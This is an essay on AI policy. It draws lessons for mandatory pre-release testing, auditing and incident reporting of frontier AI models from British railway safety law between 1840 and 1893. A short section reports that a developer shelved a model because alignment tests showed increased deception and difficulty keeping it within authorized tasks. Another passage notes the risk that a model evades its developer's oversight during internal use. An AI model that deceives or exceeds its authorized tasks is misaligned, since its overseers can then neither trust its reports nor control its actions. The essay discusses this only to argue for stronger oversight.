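# Early Railway Safety Law as a Model for Mandatory AI Safety Standards

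## Britain's early railways and the Acts that regulated them

Between 1840 and 1893 the British Parliament passed a series of Acts on railway safety. Private companies built the lines and ran the trains, and a government department, the Board of Trade, supervised them. The Board had very little power at first. It could demand notice before a line opened, send an inspector to look at it, and collect figures on accidents. Half a century later it could order a company to change its signals and brakes. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have looked back at this history because it is an early case of a state working out safety rules for a fast-growing technology that it did not own or understand especially well.

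### Steam railways after 1830

Horses had pulled wagons along rails long before 1830. The Liverpool and Manchester line, which opened on 15 September of that year, was new in using steam locomotives to carry the public between two large towns at speeds no coach could reach. The first famous railway death happened on the opening day. Charles Francis Adams, who had spent ten years as a railroad commissioner in Massachusetts, describes it in *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879). Eight trains carried the invited guests. When they stopped for water, passengers climbed down despite warnings, and William Huskisson, the member of Parliament for Liverpool, walked over to speak to the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister. The locomotive *Rocket* came up on the other track so quietly that hardly anyone noticed it. Huskisson, who was lame, tried to get round an open carriage door. The engine struck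 the door, threw him down and ran over his leg, and he died that evening.

Another locomotive rushed the injured Huskisson towards a doctor, covering seventeen miles in twenty-five minutes by Adams's figures, or about forty miles an hour. Adams blames Huskisson's carelessness for his death. That seems a little harsh, since few people there can have had practice judging the approach of a locomotive.

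Railways changed more than the speed of travel. A train driver cannot steer round an obstacle and needs a long distance to stop. One company also controlled both the track and nearly all the traffic on it, so a passenger who distrusted its methods could not choose a more careful operator on the same line.

The network still grew quickly. A member told the Commons on 23 July 1840 that ninety railway bills had become law, that only three lines had yet paid a return, and that the railway from London to Birmingham had cost an estimated £50,000 a mile, according to Hansard. By 1848 about 5,000 miles of railway were open in the United Kingdom, some 400 of them in Ireland, according to the Peel Web's history page *Railway accidents*.

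### Private Acts and the committee of 1839

Each railway company needed its own private Act of Parliament. The Act let the company take land along its route and usually set the maximum it could charge. It could also grant many other powers. Transport Policing History's *An Early Railway Accident and An Early Railway Policeman* (2026) reprints a clause from the Hull and Selby Railway Act of 1836 that let any two directors apply to the magistrates for special constables. Once appointed, these constables had the powers of ordinary constables on the company's premises.

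The limits on charges worked badly because Parliament had capped the toll for using the track, much as it would for a canal, but not the charge for pulling the train. In a debate recorded in Hansard for 31 July 1840, the member for Walsall complained that the London and Birmingham company asked £3 15s. to convey a carriage when the toll under its Act came to £1 17s. 4d. The rest was for "locomotive power", which the company could price as it liked.

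By February 1839, Charles Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, had given up on fixing railway problems one private bill at a time. He told the Commons that the committees examining private bills attended mostly to private interests and that "the public interests were too much neglected" (Hansard, 20 February 1839). He was answering a member who wanted companies to bear more responsibility for injuries caused by careless staff. In April he asked for a select committee, a group of members who take evidence and report. Many companies were applying for new powers, he argued, and Parliament ought first to find out how they had used the old ones (Hansard, 11 April 1839). Benjamin Hawes, an opponent, called the inquiry a "wanton interference with capital" and asked what public grievance had made it necessary (Hansard, 12 April 1839).

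The committee's second report came out that August, and *The Spectator* printed long extracts from it in *Regulation of Railways* (October 1839). The committee hesitated to recommend much because railways were so new, were growing so fast and had such unexpected effects. It was firmer in disagreeing with witnesses who said that the interests of the companies and the public could never diverge. When the Leeds and Selby company raised its fares, it lost 12,000 passengers but gained £1,300 in profit. The committee could not rely on competition either, because few districts would ever have a choice of two railways.

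The committee suggested a supervising board made up of the two ministers of the Board of Trade, assisted by one or two experienced engineer officers. It also recommended that no new line open to passengers before an inspection. Under the proposal, a dissatisfied board could go to court, but it could not write rules for the running of a railway. The committee declined to express any opinion on schemes for preventing collisions.

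### The Act of 1840 and its successors

A bill on roughly these lines came before the Commons in the summer of 1840. John Easthope warned against "premature legislation". He said that railways had succeeded beyond anyone's hopes, that nobody had shown a systematic abuse, and that another year's experience would give Parliament better information. Hawes asked what would stop the same kind of inspection from spreading to canals and joint-stock banks. Sir James Graham answered on safety grounds. He believed that almost every railway had carried traffic before it was properly ready, and he cited a viaduct on the Preston and Lancaster line that had recently given way, by luck without killing anyone. Hansard records that the first clause passed by 84 votes to 18.

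Even the bill's supporters wanted its powers to be weak. The minister who headed the Board of Trade said the committee on the bill had preferred to leave the powers "inoperative" at first, because nobody had yet proved that a government department needed stronger ones. In the House of Lords, the Earl of Clarendon called the bill "an experimental measure" and a compromise, and said the Board would ask for more powers at once if these fell short. The exchange is in Hansard for 4 August 1840.

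The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840*, dated 10 August, required companies to give the Board of Trade a month's notice before opening a line. A company that failed to do so forfeited £20 for each day the line stayed open. The Act also let the Board demand statistical returns, in a set form, on traffic, charges and every accident involving personal injury. A company that wilfully withheld them faced the same daily penalty. The Board could also appoint inspectors to enter and examine any railway, provided that they had not been directors or paid officers of a railway company within the past year. It usually chose army engineers, who became known as inspecting officers.

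Parliament added more powers over the next half-century, many of them to obtain information. The *Railway Regulation Act 1842* required companies to report serious accidents within forty-eight hours, with a penalty of £5 a day for wilfully failing to do so. The *Railway Regulation Act 1844* mostly concerned fares, profits and a possible state purchase of the lines, but it also set a minimum standard for third-class carriages. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1868* required companies to give passengers on longer runs some way of alerting the crew. Two Acts of the 1870s, the *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, &c.) 1873* and the Railway Returns (Continuous Brakes) Act of 1878, required companies to report on their equipment but not to change it. Companies could not be compelled to change their signalling or brakes until the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*.

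| Year | What the Act added |
|---|---|
| 1840 | Notice before a line opened, returns of traffic and accidents, government inspectors |
| 1842 | Power to postpone the opening of an unsafe line; prompt notice of serious accidents |
| 1844 | A cheap daily train on new lines, with seats and protection from the weather |
| 1868 | A means for passengers to alert the crew on trains running over twenty miles without a stop |
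| 1871 | Stronger powers to investigate accidents, hold formal inquiries and publish the findings |
| 1873 | Returns on signalling; simpler renewal of an order postponing an opening |
| 1878 | Returns on the use of continuous brakes |
| 1889 | Power to order the block system, interlocking and continuous automatic brakes; returns of overtime |
| 1893 | Power to make companies reduce excessive working hours |

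### Block, interlocking and brakes

The equipment in the Act of 1889 answers three different ways of wrecking a train.

On the early lines, staff kept trains apart by waiting a set number of minutes after one train left before sending the next. Under this time-interval working, nobody at the starting point knew where the first train had got to. Adams relates that on 23 December 1832 a train was standing in dense fog at Rainhill station, on the Liverpool and Manchester line. A second train, which had left Manchester forty-five minutes after it, came into view 150 yards away, too late to stop, and the collision killed one passenger. Under the block system, a company divides its line into sections, and a signalman admits a train to a section only when the train ahead has left it. This would have kept the second train out of the section containing Rainhill while the first stood at the platform.

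Interlocking guards against mistakes at junctions. A signalman uses levers to work the signals and the points, which are the movable rails that direct a train onto one line or another. Suppose he sets the points for a branch line, forgets, and then tries to give an express on the main line a clear signal. A mechanical link between the levers keeps the signal lever locked until he has put the points back, so his lapse doesn't send the express down the branch line.

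A continuous brake acts on every vehicle of a train at once. Without one, a driver depended on the engine's brakes and on men working hand brakes further back. Adams gives the example of an accident at Angola, New York, in 1867. A bent axle threw the last carriage off the rails about 1,200 feet before a bridge. The crew could not stop in that distance, and the carriage toppled off the bridge and caught fire, killing some forty-one people. Adams blames the deaths chiefly on the inability to stop. In the Act of 1889, Parliament required continuous brakes to be automatic, meaning that they must apply themselves if their own connection fails, so that when a train breaks in two, both halves stop.

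### Did the law follow accidents?

The common summary that railway law followed accidents is fair for compulsory equipment. Parliament passed the Act of 1889 in the same summer as the Armagh disaster, which killed eighty people. The summary is mostly wrong for the Act of 1840, though accidents happened close enough to that Act that the dates need checking.

The first accident that a Board of Trade inspector reported on happened at Howden, on the Hull and Selby line. A heavy iron casting fell from a wagon near the front of a mixed train and derailed the carriages behind it, killing five people. The accident did not prompt the bill that created the inspectorate, because the bill was already before Parliament. The inquest jury's verdict, quoted in Transport Policing History, dated the accident to 7 August 1840. The Commons had passed the bill on 31 July and the Lords had given it a second reading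 on 4 August, so Howden can have influenced, at most, the last three days before it became law. One web page, *Details of the Fatal Accident*, dates the accident to 24 July, but the newspaper reports it cites run from 10 to 15 August and fit the later date much better. Even 24 July was a day after the Commons had voted for the first clause.

There had been no earlier catastrophe either. Adams writes that for about eleven years after Huskisson's death, no railway disaster caused any considerable loss of life. The first official returns, which the Peel Web reprints, list 22 deaths and 131 injuries in the last five months of 1840 alone, but those deaths came from 28 accidents, an average of less than one each. Adams was looking for disasters and worked largely from newspapers, as he says in his preface, so he would have missed small accidents that killed one or two people. The official count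 is also incomplete, because the Board had not asked companies to report accidents to staff that did not endanger the public. There are no comparable figures for the 1830s, because the duty to report accidents to the Board began with the Act.

Members of Parliament knew of injuries and narrow escapes. Adams describes a train that broke an axle at about thirty miles an hour in April 1836 and rolled down a twenty-foot embankment with its passengers locked inside. Nobody died, which he calls one chance in a thousand. Graham's viaduct was a similar warning. Yet members debated monopoly at least as much as danger. Wellington had been a few feet from Huskisson when a locomotive fatally injured him in 1830. In the Lords ten years later, according to Hansard, Wellington complained that the railways had driven the stage coaches off the road and that he had almost had to set up one of his own.

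The Act of 1840 was partly anticipatory. Parliament acted on small accidents, near misses and a distrust of monopolies, before any disaster had compelled it to. The lack of a disaster may also explain why the Act was so mild. The government could win a majority for notice, inspection and statistics, and it did not try for much more.

### Frontier models and the same choice

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of text and other data, which produces the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers that no engineer wrote by hand. To release the model, the developer can keep the weights on its own computers and give the public access through an app or a paid connection, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer that keeps the weights can still withdraw the model,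 as a railway company could close a line, but one that publishes them cannot recall the copies. Developers also use models inside their own companies before any release, so "before release" is a less definite point than "before opening" was for a railway. A pre-deployment standard is a safety requirement that a system must meet before release or use.

Lawmakers considering mandatory AI safety standards are in a similar position to the Commons in July 1840. The technology is spreading fast, and the companies that build it know most about it. They can argue, as Easthope did, that their interests are the same as the public's and that another year would bring better information. Waiting has an advantage, since rules written early may target the wrong thing, but the evidence may then come from a disaster. The comparison is weakest on causes. Anyone could understand what a falling casting or an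 unfinished viaduct had done, whereas an AI developer often cannot trace a failure to an identifiable part or rule, even afterwards.

A few writers have already linked railways and AI. Parsons, Rivett and Anderson (2023), in *What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us*, reinterpret a selection of steam-age accidents, including Huskisson's, for cars that depend on machine learning. They expect some accidents to be inevitable because such systems may meet situations that nobody foresaw. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, starts with the federal commission that the US Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads. He argues that governments need expertise to manage a new technology, but that this expertise makes their decisions harder for courts and the public to check. His proposals cover the use of AI by government agencies, not safety rules for AI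 developers.

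## Inspection before a railway opened and testing before an AI system is released

Under the Act of 1840, an inspector could examine a new railway and judge it dangerous, but he could not stop it from opening. Companies had to give a month's notice before opening either a goods or a passenger line, and anybody who wilfully obstructed an inspector risked a fine of up to £10. The UK Parliament barred recent railway directors and officers from becoming inspectors, but it did not stop inspectors from leaving to join a railway company.

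### Two notices and a power to postpone

The UK Parliament filled that gap in 1842. A company now had to give two notices before it carried passengers. One, given at least a month ahead, said that it intended to open the line. The other, given at least ten days ahead, named the date by which the company thought the line would be complete enough for safe travel and ready for inspection. The company therefore had to state its own judgment about safety before the officer arrived. The clause no longer covered goods lines.

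An officer who thought that opening a line would endanger the public reported this in writing to the Board, with his grounds. The Act allowed only two grounds: incomplete works or track, and "Insufficiency of the Establishment for working", meaning that the company lacked the staff or arrangements to run trains safely. The Board could then order a postponement of up to one month, and could renew it as often as an officer returned and reported the same thing. An order bound the company only if a copy of the report came with it, so the Board had to disclose its reasons and the company knew what it had to fix.

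The penalty stayed at £20 a day and now covered opening against an order as well as opening without notice. Its effect on a company depended on the length of the line. Captain Douglas Galton's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade* gives average receipts for 1858. Irish railways took £1,041 a mile that year and spent 40 per cent of it on working the trains. At those rates a twelve-mile line made a profit of about £20 a day, all of which the penalty would have taken. English railways took £2,939 a mile and spent half, leaving about £400 a day for a line of a hundred miles. A company opening a line of that length could have treated the fine as a minor expense. However, few companies opened a hundred miles at once, and a new branch probably earned less than the average.

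### Comber to Ballynahinch, 1858

The Belfast and County Down company went through the whole procedure in the summer of 1858 with a single-track line of about twelve miles, from Comber to Ballynahinch. On 18 June it gave the ten days' notice that the line would soon be ready. Five days later its chief engineer, Sir John MacNeill, went over the works and found them less advanced than he had expected, so the company withdrew the notice. The Board had already instructed an officer to inspect the line, and he still submitted a report.

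Captain Tyler, in *Reports of Inspections of New Lines of Railway*, approved of the heavy rails but listed several problems. Comber had no junction signals yet, rock stuck out too close to where the carriages would pass, some level crossings had no gates, and Ballynahinch had no buffer at the end of the track. He suggested a change to the ironwork of one bridge. He also wanted a certificate explaining how the company would work the single line safely, and the company supplied one within days. To keep trains from colliding, the company would never have more than one engine in steam between Comber and Ballynahinch, unless two were pulling the same train.

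Lieutenant-Colonel Yolland came on 15 July and found much of the work on Tyler's list still undone. In one place the rails lay almost on the bare ground. He added that the posts holding up the roof at Comber station stood too close to the track, and that the signalman could not see from where he worked some of the distant signals, which warn a driver well before a station. Yolland also wanted the company to rehang these signals so that they would show danger if the wire broke. Two days later the Board postponed the opening for a month and enclosed his report with its decision.

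The third officer, Captain Ross, arrived on 10 August. The fencing now appeared complete, and the company had moved the roof posts from 2 feet 9 inches to 5 feet from the platform edge. Ross would have liked another foot but accepted the new distance. However, several signals and the buffers were still missing, so the Board postponed the opening for another month.

Yolland had also noticed a level crossing at Saintfield that Parliament had never authorised. The company had permission for a level crossing at another road nearby, but had built a bridge there instead. Its directors told the Board on 16 August that they had learned of the mistake only in the last few days, although the Board had sent them Yolland's report a month earlier. They signed a deed promising to ask Parliament to legalise the crossing and, if that failed, to build a bridge. Ross visited the site and passed on the directors'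 claim that the townspeople rather preferred the crossing. He advised that if the Board wanted a bridge, it would be cheaper to take the road under the railway, for about £1,600.

Ross found the rest of the line in order on 30 August. On 8 September, seventy-four days after Tyler's report, the Board let the line open, provided the company kept to one engine in steam and started work at once on a bridge at Saintfield.

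The second condition was hard to justify under the Act, because an unauthorised crossing was not obviously an incomplete work and Ross had no other objection left. The Board was using its power to delay the opening to bargain for something it might not have been able to order outright. The bargain was weak because the £20 penalty applied to opening a line against an order, and the Act of 1842 set no penalty for a company that opened with permission and then broke its promises.

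### How often the Board postponed an opening

Postponements like the one at Ballynahinch were clearly routine. The contents list of Galton's report includes thirty-nine stretches of line whose opening the Board postponed in 1858, five of them belonging to the London and North Western, one of the largest companies in the country. Galton does not say how many lines the officers inspected, so the rate of postponement is unknown. As a rough guide, eighteen of the twenty-nine lines he names as worth notice among those opened that year also appear in the list of postponements. He selected those twenty-nine, so the proportion may not hold for every opening.

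The officers may have been strict, or companies may have given notice too early, as the Belfast company did, and let a government engineer list their unfinished work. Early notice seems likely to explain at least part of the total. A company lost almost nothing by giving notice early, and a competent contractor would already have known about most of the faults at Ballynahinch.

Repeated visits cost the Board money because the Act of 1842 required it to send an officer again each time it renewed a postponement, even if the company had not fixed the faults already found. In 1873 the UK Parliament let the Board extend a postponement by up to a month at a time without a new inspection, unless the company stated that it had done everything the officer required. This kept an unfinished line shut until the company said it had finished the work or the Board was satisfied in some other way.

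### What the officers checked and what they missed

The early inspectors had no set procedure. According to Warburton's *The Railway Inspectorate*, they learned by studying the practices of the companies they inspected, and the Board first circulated a list of requirements on 29 April 1858, two months before Tyler went to Ballynahinch. Later editions were more exact. The 1860 edition, for example, limited the stress on wrought iron in bridges to five tons per square inch. The requirements were not statutory, and an inspector could relax them where he thought it safe.

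The officers were good at finding problems they could see or measure on the day, but the system left a lot unchecked. Warburton lists goods lines, renewals and maintenance as outside it, and adds that nobody in government controlled the design of locomotives and rolling stock. The Act of 1840 let inspectors examine engines and carriages, but in 1842 a bad engine was not among the grounds for postponing an opening.

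The other difficulty was that an officer inspected a railway when it was new, and some bridges that passed inspection later fell. When a member of Parliament raised the fall of a railway bridge in December 1882, Joseph Chamberlain, then President of the Board of Trade, replied that Parliament had never given the Board a duty to survey bridges and rolling stock periodically. According to Hansard, he thought such a duty would need "an army of officials" and would increase the danger by making the companies feel less responsible.

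Chamberlain's second argument is a serious one, because a company with a government certificate has an excuse when something breaks. But the argument applies equally to the inspection of new lines, which the Board had carried out for forty years and which he was not proposing to stop.

The UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871*, extended the notice requirement and the power to postpone opening to any additional line, deviation, station, junction or level crossing that a company built onto a passenger railway after the first inspection. The Board of Trade could excuse a company from giving notice of such works. The Act also gave inspectors the power to summon a company's staff and demand its documents, but forbade them to interfere in its affairs.

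In practice the Board had already been inspecting some additions. In June 1858 it postponed the opening of second tracks that the Dublin and Belfast Junction company had laid beside a line already in use. Tyler went to see the new rails and noticed that a wooden viaduct near Dunleer, nearly ten years old, had beams "in rather a bad state", so he recommended a thorough examination. No rule would have provided for his visit if the company had not been adding a track.

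### What the law requires before an AI release

Laws on frontier models mostly require developers to test their own products and describe the results. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes furthest, placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave (adversarial testing), and assess and reduce any risks found.

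The Commission published a voluntary code of practice with more detailed provisions in July 2025. Developers that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model's risks and tests around the time they put the model on the market. In many cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. The Office does not have to approve the report before the release.

The Commission does have strong powers once a model is on sale. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties. It can also evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Unlike the Board of Trade's £20 fine, a fine tied to turnover grows with the company.

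California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety information but does not require an official to approve a model's release. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

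New York came closer to prohibiting unsafe releases. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade developers to release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it left the first judgement of what was unreasonable to the developer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after securing amendments that moved it towards California's disclosure model. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

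Governments also do some testing themselves. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023 without statutory powers, and it has tested models by agreement with their developers. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. These arrangements gave neither body the power to block a model's release.

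| Regime | Who tests | Who can delay or stop a release | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways from 1842 | A government officer | The Board of Trade, for a month at a time | Incomplete works or track; inadequate working arrangements |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the Commission may also evaluate | The developer beforehand; the Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal afterwards | Breach of the Act or serious systemic risk |
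| California, SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Its own published framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | Its own safety policy |
| UK and US institutes | Government staff, by agreement | The developer | Its own reading of the findings |

None of these regimes has an equivalent of Yolland's visit in July 1858, when a government officer inspected the line before it opened and his report was enough to keep it shut. The institutes are in some ways weaker than the inspectors of 1840, who could at least enter a railway without the company's permission. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outside testing depends on permission, so most assessors work from public information and public products. Those who get more access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and the developer can influence when they test,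 what they test and what they publish.

The Victorian Board of Trade could stop a railway from opening but had little power over it afterwards, whereas the European Commission has no routine say before an AI model's release but a great deal of power after it. The European approach may be sensible for a model that the developer can still withdraw. It makes much less sense once the developer has published the weights, because a recall order cannot remove the copies that others have downloaded. For those models, the case for inspection before release is at least as strong as it was for railways.

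### OpenAI's own refusal

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, without a regulator ordering it to. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal for the story. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and was hard to keep within the tasks it was authorized to perform.

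This counts in favour of internal testing, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a competitive market and evidently had tests that a model could fail. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it could have lowered the standard without outside approval.

The Belfast company did something similar in June 1858, when it withdrew its notice after MacNeill told his employers that the line was not ready. Yet three weeks later, when the company had to satisfy Yolland, much of Tyler's list was still undone. A company's honest view that it is nearly ready can differ quite a bit from an outsider's.

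Brundage and colleagues want private outside auditors to check AI companies' safety claims against confidential material, including the insides of models, training records and interviews with staff. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still take much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet do this in practice. The proposal also includes a waiting period for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, which would close the gap that Parliament left in 1840.

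Private auditors would spare governments from hiring all the expertise themselves. But an auditor who depends on developers for fees has a reason to be lenient, which the Board's army engineers did not have. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and call for other ways of paying auditors and a separate body to oversee them. Their scheme would produce better information, but an adverse finding would not delay a release unless a law, a customer or an insurer attached a consequence to it.

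### Internal use, before any opening

Railway law could rely heavily on inspection before opening because that was when the public first rode the trains. The inspection was meant to protect passengers, and a line that carried only goods did not need it. This left out railway workers, who made up most of the dead in Galton's figures for 1858. Accidents that year killed 51 passengers and 131 people who worked for the companies or their contractors.

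The release date is a worse dividing line for AI than the opening date is for railways, since a new model may already have spent weeks or months working inside the company, writing software, running experiments or helping to train the next model. Some of that work requires access to the company's own systems. An unopened railway can kill people on the line, but a model with a network connection and permission to run programs could affect computers elsewhere before its developer has released anything. Thieves might also steal the model's weights, which would let them run it even if it had not passed any release test.

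Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They point out that testing a finished product in isolation can miss harm from a model that the company never offers to customers.

The California law partly addresses this. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries give the state some information about models that the public has not seen, but they do not let an official examine a model or order the company to stop using it.

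European law is less clear. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but signatories to the code of practice are expected to consider systemic risk throughout a model's life. A developer could plausibly describe much of its internal work as development. For safety purposes, though, an agent that writes the company's production software is already in use.

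A closer counterpart to the 1842 rule would require notice and testing before a model first receives a specified level of access inside the company. That level would be difficult to define, and developers need to run models to test them. They could start in a sealed environment and widen the model's access as results came in. Ballynahinch is a loose precedent, since the company could open the line before the bridge at Saintfield was built by running only one engine in steam at a time.

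### Models that change after release

Brundage and colleagues identify three ways an AI system changes after it has been tested and released: the developer adjusts the model, the developer alters the software around it, or people start using the system in new ways. An audit that was accurate when it was finished may be misleading within days or weeks.

The Act of 1871 offers a fair match for new versions of a model, which resemble new junctions on an inspected line because they can create dangers that the original did not have. SB 53 likewise requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The European code asks its signatories to update their reports when something undermines the earlier conclusion about risk, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. Both duties fall on the developer, whereas under the Act of 1871 a government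 officer could return with the power to postpone the opening.

A new junction is also much easier to recognise than a substantial change to an AI system. A developer may make many adjustments in a month, and each may look minor. It may also leave the weights unchanged but connect the model to a tool that lets it send email or run code, which can matter more for safety than a new round of training. A rule that requires a retest only when the weights change would miss that. Testers could not keep up if every edit required a retest, so some version of the Board's power to excuse minor works seems unavoidable.

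Railway inspection also had trouble with changes in use. In April 1910 Charles Duncan, a member of Parliament, asked whether anyone retested bridges as they aged and as locomotives and trains grew heavier. The President of the Board of Trade replied that inspecting officers tested every bridge before it carried passengers, and that the company was then responsible for upkeep (Hansard, 1910). A bridge could therefore carry loads that nobody had considered at its inspection, without any new construction that would prompt another one. Similarly, a business may use a model to run parts of its operations when developers tested it only as a writing assistant, without a new version that would prompt further testing.

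Brundage and colleagues would have auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse automatically when any of them ceased to hold. Major releases and serious incidents would prompt new reviews, while software would monitor continuously for smaller changes. Chamberlain could reject regular surveys in 1882 partly because each one required someone to inspect a bridge in person. An AI developer can record changes to its systems automatically and rerun many tests overnight, so the effort involved is a weaker reason to refuse repeat inspections than it was for the Board of Trade. Questions that take longer to answer, such as whether managers listen to bad test results, would still require people to visit and ask.

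## Compulsory reports of accidents and near misses

Once a railway had opened, the Board of Trade depended on the company to tell it what went wrong. Parliament created two kinds of compulsory report, the statistical return and the urgent notice. From 1842 to 1871 the law barred the use of some returns as evidence in court.

### Returns, notices and a promise of secrecy

The Act of 1840 let the Board demand accident returns, which companies had to deliver within thirty days. The Board had to ask every company for the same return at the same time, unless it exempted one and recorded its reasons. This made the figures comparable and stopped officials from singling out a company they disliked. The UK Parliament also made it a criminal offence for a company's officer to wilfully make a false return.

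A return could arrive long after the accident, so in 1842 the UK Parliament also required companies to report accidents within forty-eight hours, without being asked. This applied only to accidents that seriously injured a member of the public using the railway. The penalty for wilfully failing to report was £5 a day, or £1,825 for a full year.

The same Act let the Board order a company to deliver, within fourteen days, a return of serious accidents "whether attended with personal Injury or not". This was the first clause to cover near misses, though companies had to report them only when the Board asked. The returns were "privileged Communications" and could not be used as evidence in any court, but the forty-eight-hour notice had no such protection.

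The protection matters because a company can hide a near miss more easily than an injury. When a passenger loses a leg, the surgeon and many other passengers know about it, so the company gains little by silence. When a signalman lets two trains onto the same track and one driver manages to stop, perhaps three people know, all of them company employees. If the company reports this to the Board and two trains collide at the same spot a month later, an injured passenger's lawyer would want the report because it proves that the directors knew of the danger.

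A company could lose far more in court than it would be fined for failing to report. In his *Letter to the Registrar General on the Causes of Death in England*, a survey of deaths in 1868, the statistician William Farr mentions a jury at Lewes that awarded a widow and her three children £9,750 against a railway company. For that sum, a company could have withheld a report for more than five years at £5 a day. A careful solicitor would have told the directors to write down as little as possible. The privilege removed that reason to withhold information, at least from the return itself. The passenger could still sue and call the signalman as a witness.

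Even crude returns were useful. In a report of February 1842, reprinted by The Peel Web, the Board's railway officers counted seventeen collisions in eight months in which one train ran into another ahead of it on the same line, and five in the next nine months. They attributed much of the drop to the fixed signals, better tail lamps and proper timetables that the Board had recommended. The numbers are small and the officers were judging the results of their own advice, but without the returns they could not have known which kind of accident to work on.

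### What changed in 1871

The UK Parliament rewrote the duty in 1871. A company now had to report any accident in the working of its railway that killed or injured "any person whomsoever", including its own staff. It also had to report every collision involving a passenger train and every derailment of one, even if nobody was hurt. The Board could add other dangerous kinds of accident to the list by order. The company had to send notice by the earliest practicable post, or by telegraph if the Board required it. The penalty became up to £20 for each offence, and a prosecutor no longer had to show that the omission was wilful.

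Companies therefore had to report, without being asked, some near misses that the Board could previously only ask about. The new test was also much easier to apply, because whether a passenger train had derailed was a matter of fact, while whether an accident was "serious" was a matter of opinion.

The 1871 Act repealed the clause that promised secrecy, as the UK Parliament's official text of the 1842 Act records, and put nothing similar in its place. The Board now had to publish the findings of any inquiry it ordered into an accident. Parliament may have thought secrecy unnecessary because many people witness the derailment of a passenger train. But secrecy had mattered most for less noticeable events, such as two trains stopping just short of each other, and companies did not have to report those unless the Board added them to the list.

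### The missing railwaymen

Before 1871, the official figures omitted most railway deaths. The requirement to give notice of accidents within forty-eight hours did not cover staff, and the Board of Trade did not at first ask for reports of accidents that endangered only staff.

The gap lasted nearly thirty years. In March 1869 a member of Parliament asked about two Great Western employees who had died crossing the line at Swindon station. According to Hansard, John Bright, then President of the Board of Trade, replied that the Board had received no report and had no power to compel one. His answer is puzzling, because the Act of 1840 had let the Board demand returns of all accidents involving injury and did not exclude staff. Bright seems to have been thinking only of the notice required since 1842. He promised to write to the companies for the information.

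Farr compared the railway deaths registered in 1868 with those the companies reported. He worked at the General Register Office, which recorded deaths in England and Wales and their causes, so his figures did not come from the railway companies. The register showed 797 people killed on railways that year, but the companies had reported 150 deaths to the Board of Trade. Farr subtracted 24 suicides, 53 passengers, and 34 trespassers and people killed at level crossings from the register's total. The remaining 686 "must have been chiefly" employees of the companies and their contractors.

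Farr's case against the passenger figures was weaker. The companies were confident of them, and he thought them too low mainly because companies probably left out people who died some weeks after an accident. He was inferring how clerks compiled the returns and did not find a list of passengers missing from them. He still used the companies' total of 105 passenger deaths over three years to calculate insurance premiums. The register also had gaps, with no details for dozens of the railway deaths.

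Later returns support his claim about the staff. In the Lords in 1866, the Marquess of Clanricarde read out the official totals for 1859 to 1864, printed in Hansard, which average 234 deaths a year. He added that the figures for staff were admittedly incomplete. For 1871 to 1878, nearly all of it after the new Act, Adams gives a British total of 9,113 deaths, or about 1,140 a year. Traffic had grown, but hardly enough to explain a fivefold increase, so most of the increase must be deaths that companies had previously left out. The totals alone would have suggested that the Act of 1871 had made the railways far more dangerous.

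### When the dead outnumber the injured

Farr needed a second set of records. A regulator without one can still look for figures that are implausible in themselves, starting with the ratio of injuries to deaths. Injuries are much easier to leave out than deaths, which involve a coroner or a registrar.

The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856 shows the difference. Companies reported 27 passengers killed and 298 injured, or about eleven injuries for each death. For staff they reported 142 killed and only 80 injured. A man struck by an express seldom survived, but the report also gives 12 killed and 7 injured while coupling or uncoupling moving vehicles, some of them crushed between the buffers. Many men must have lost fingers or broken ribs that way and lived, so the companies apparently reported the deaths but left out many of the injuries.

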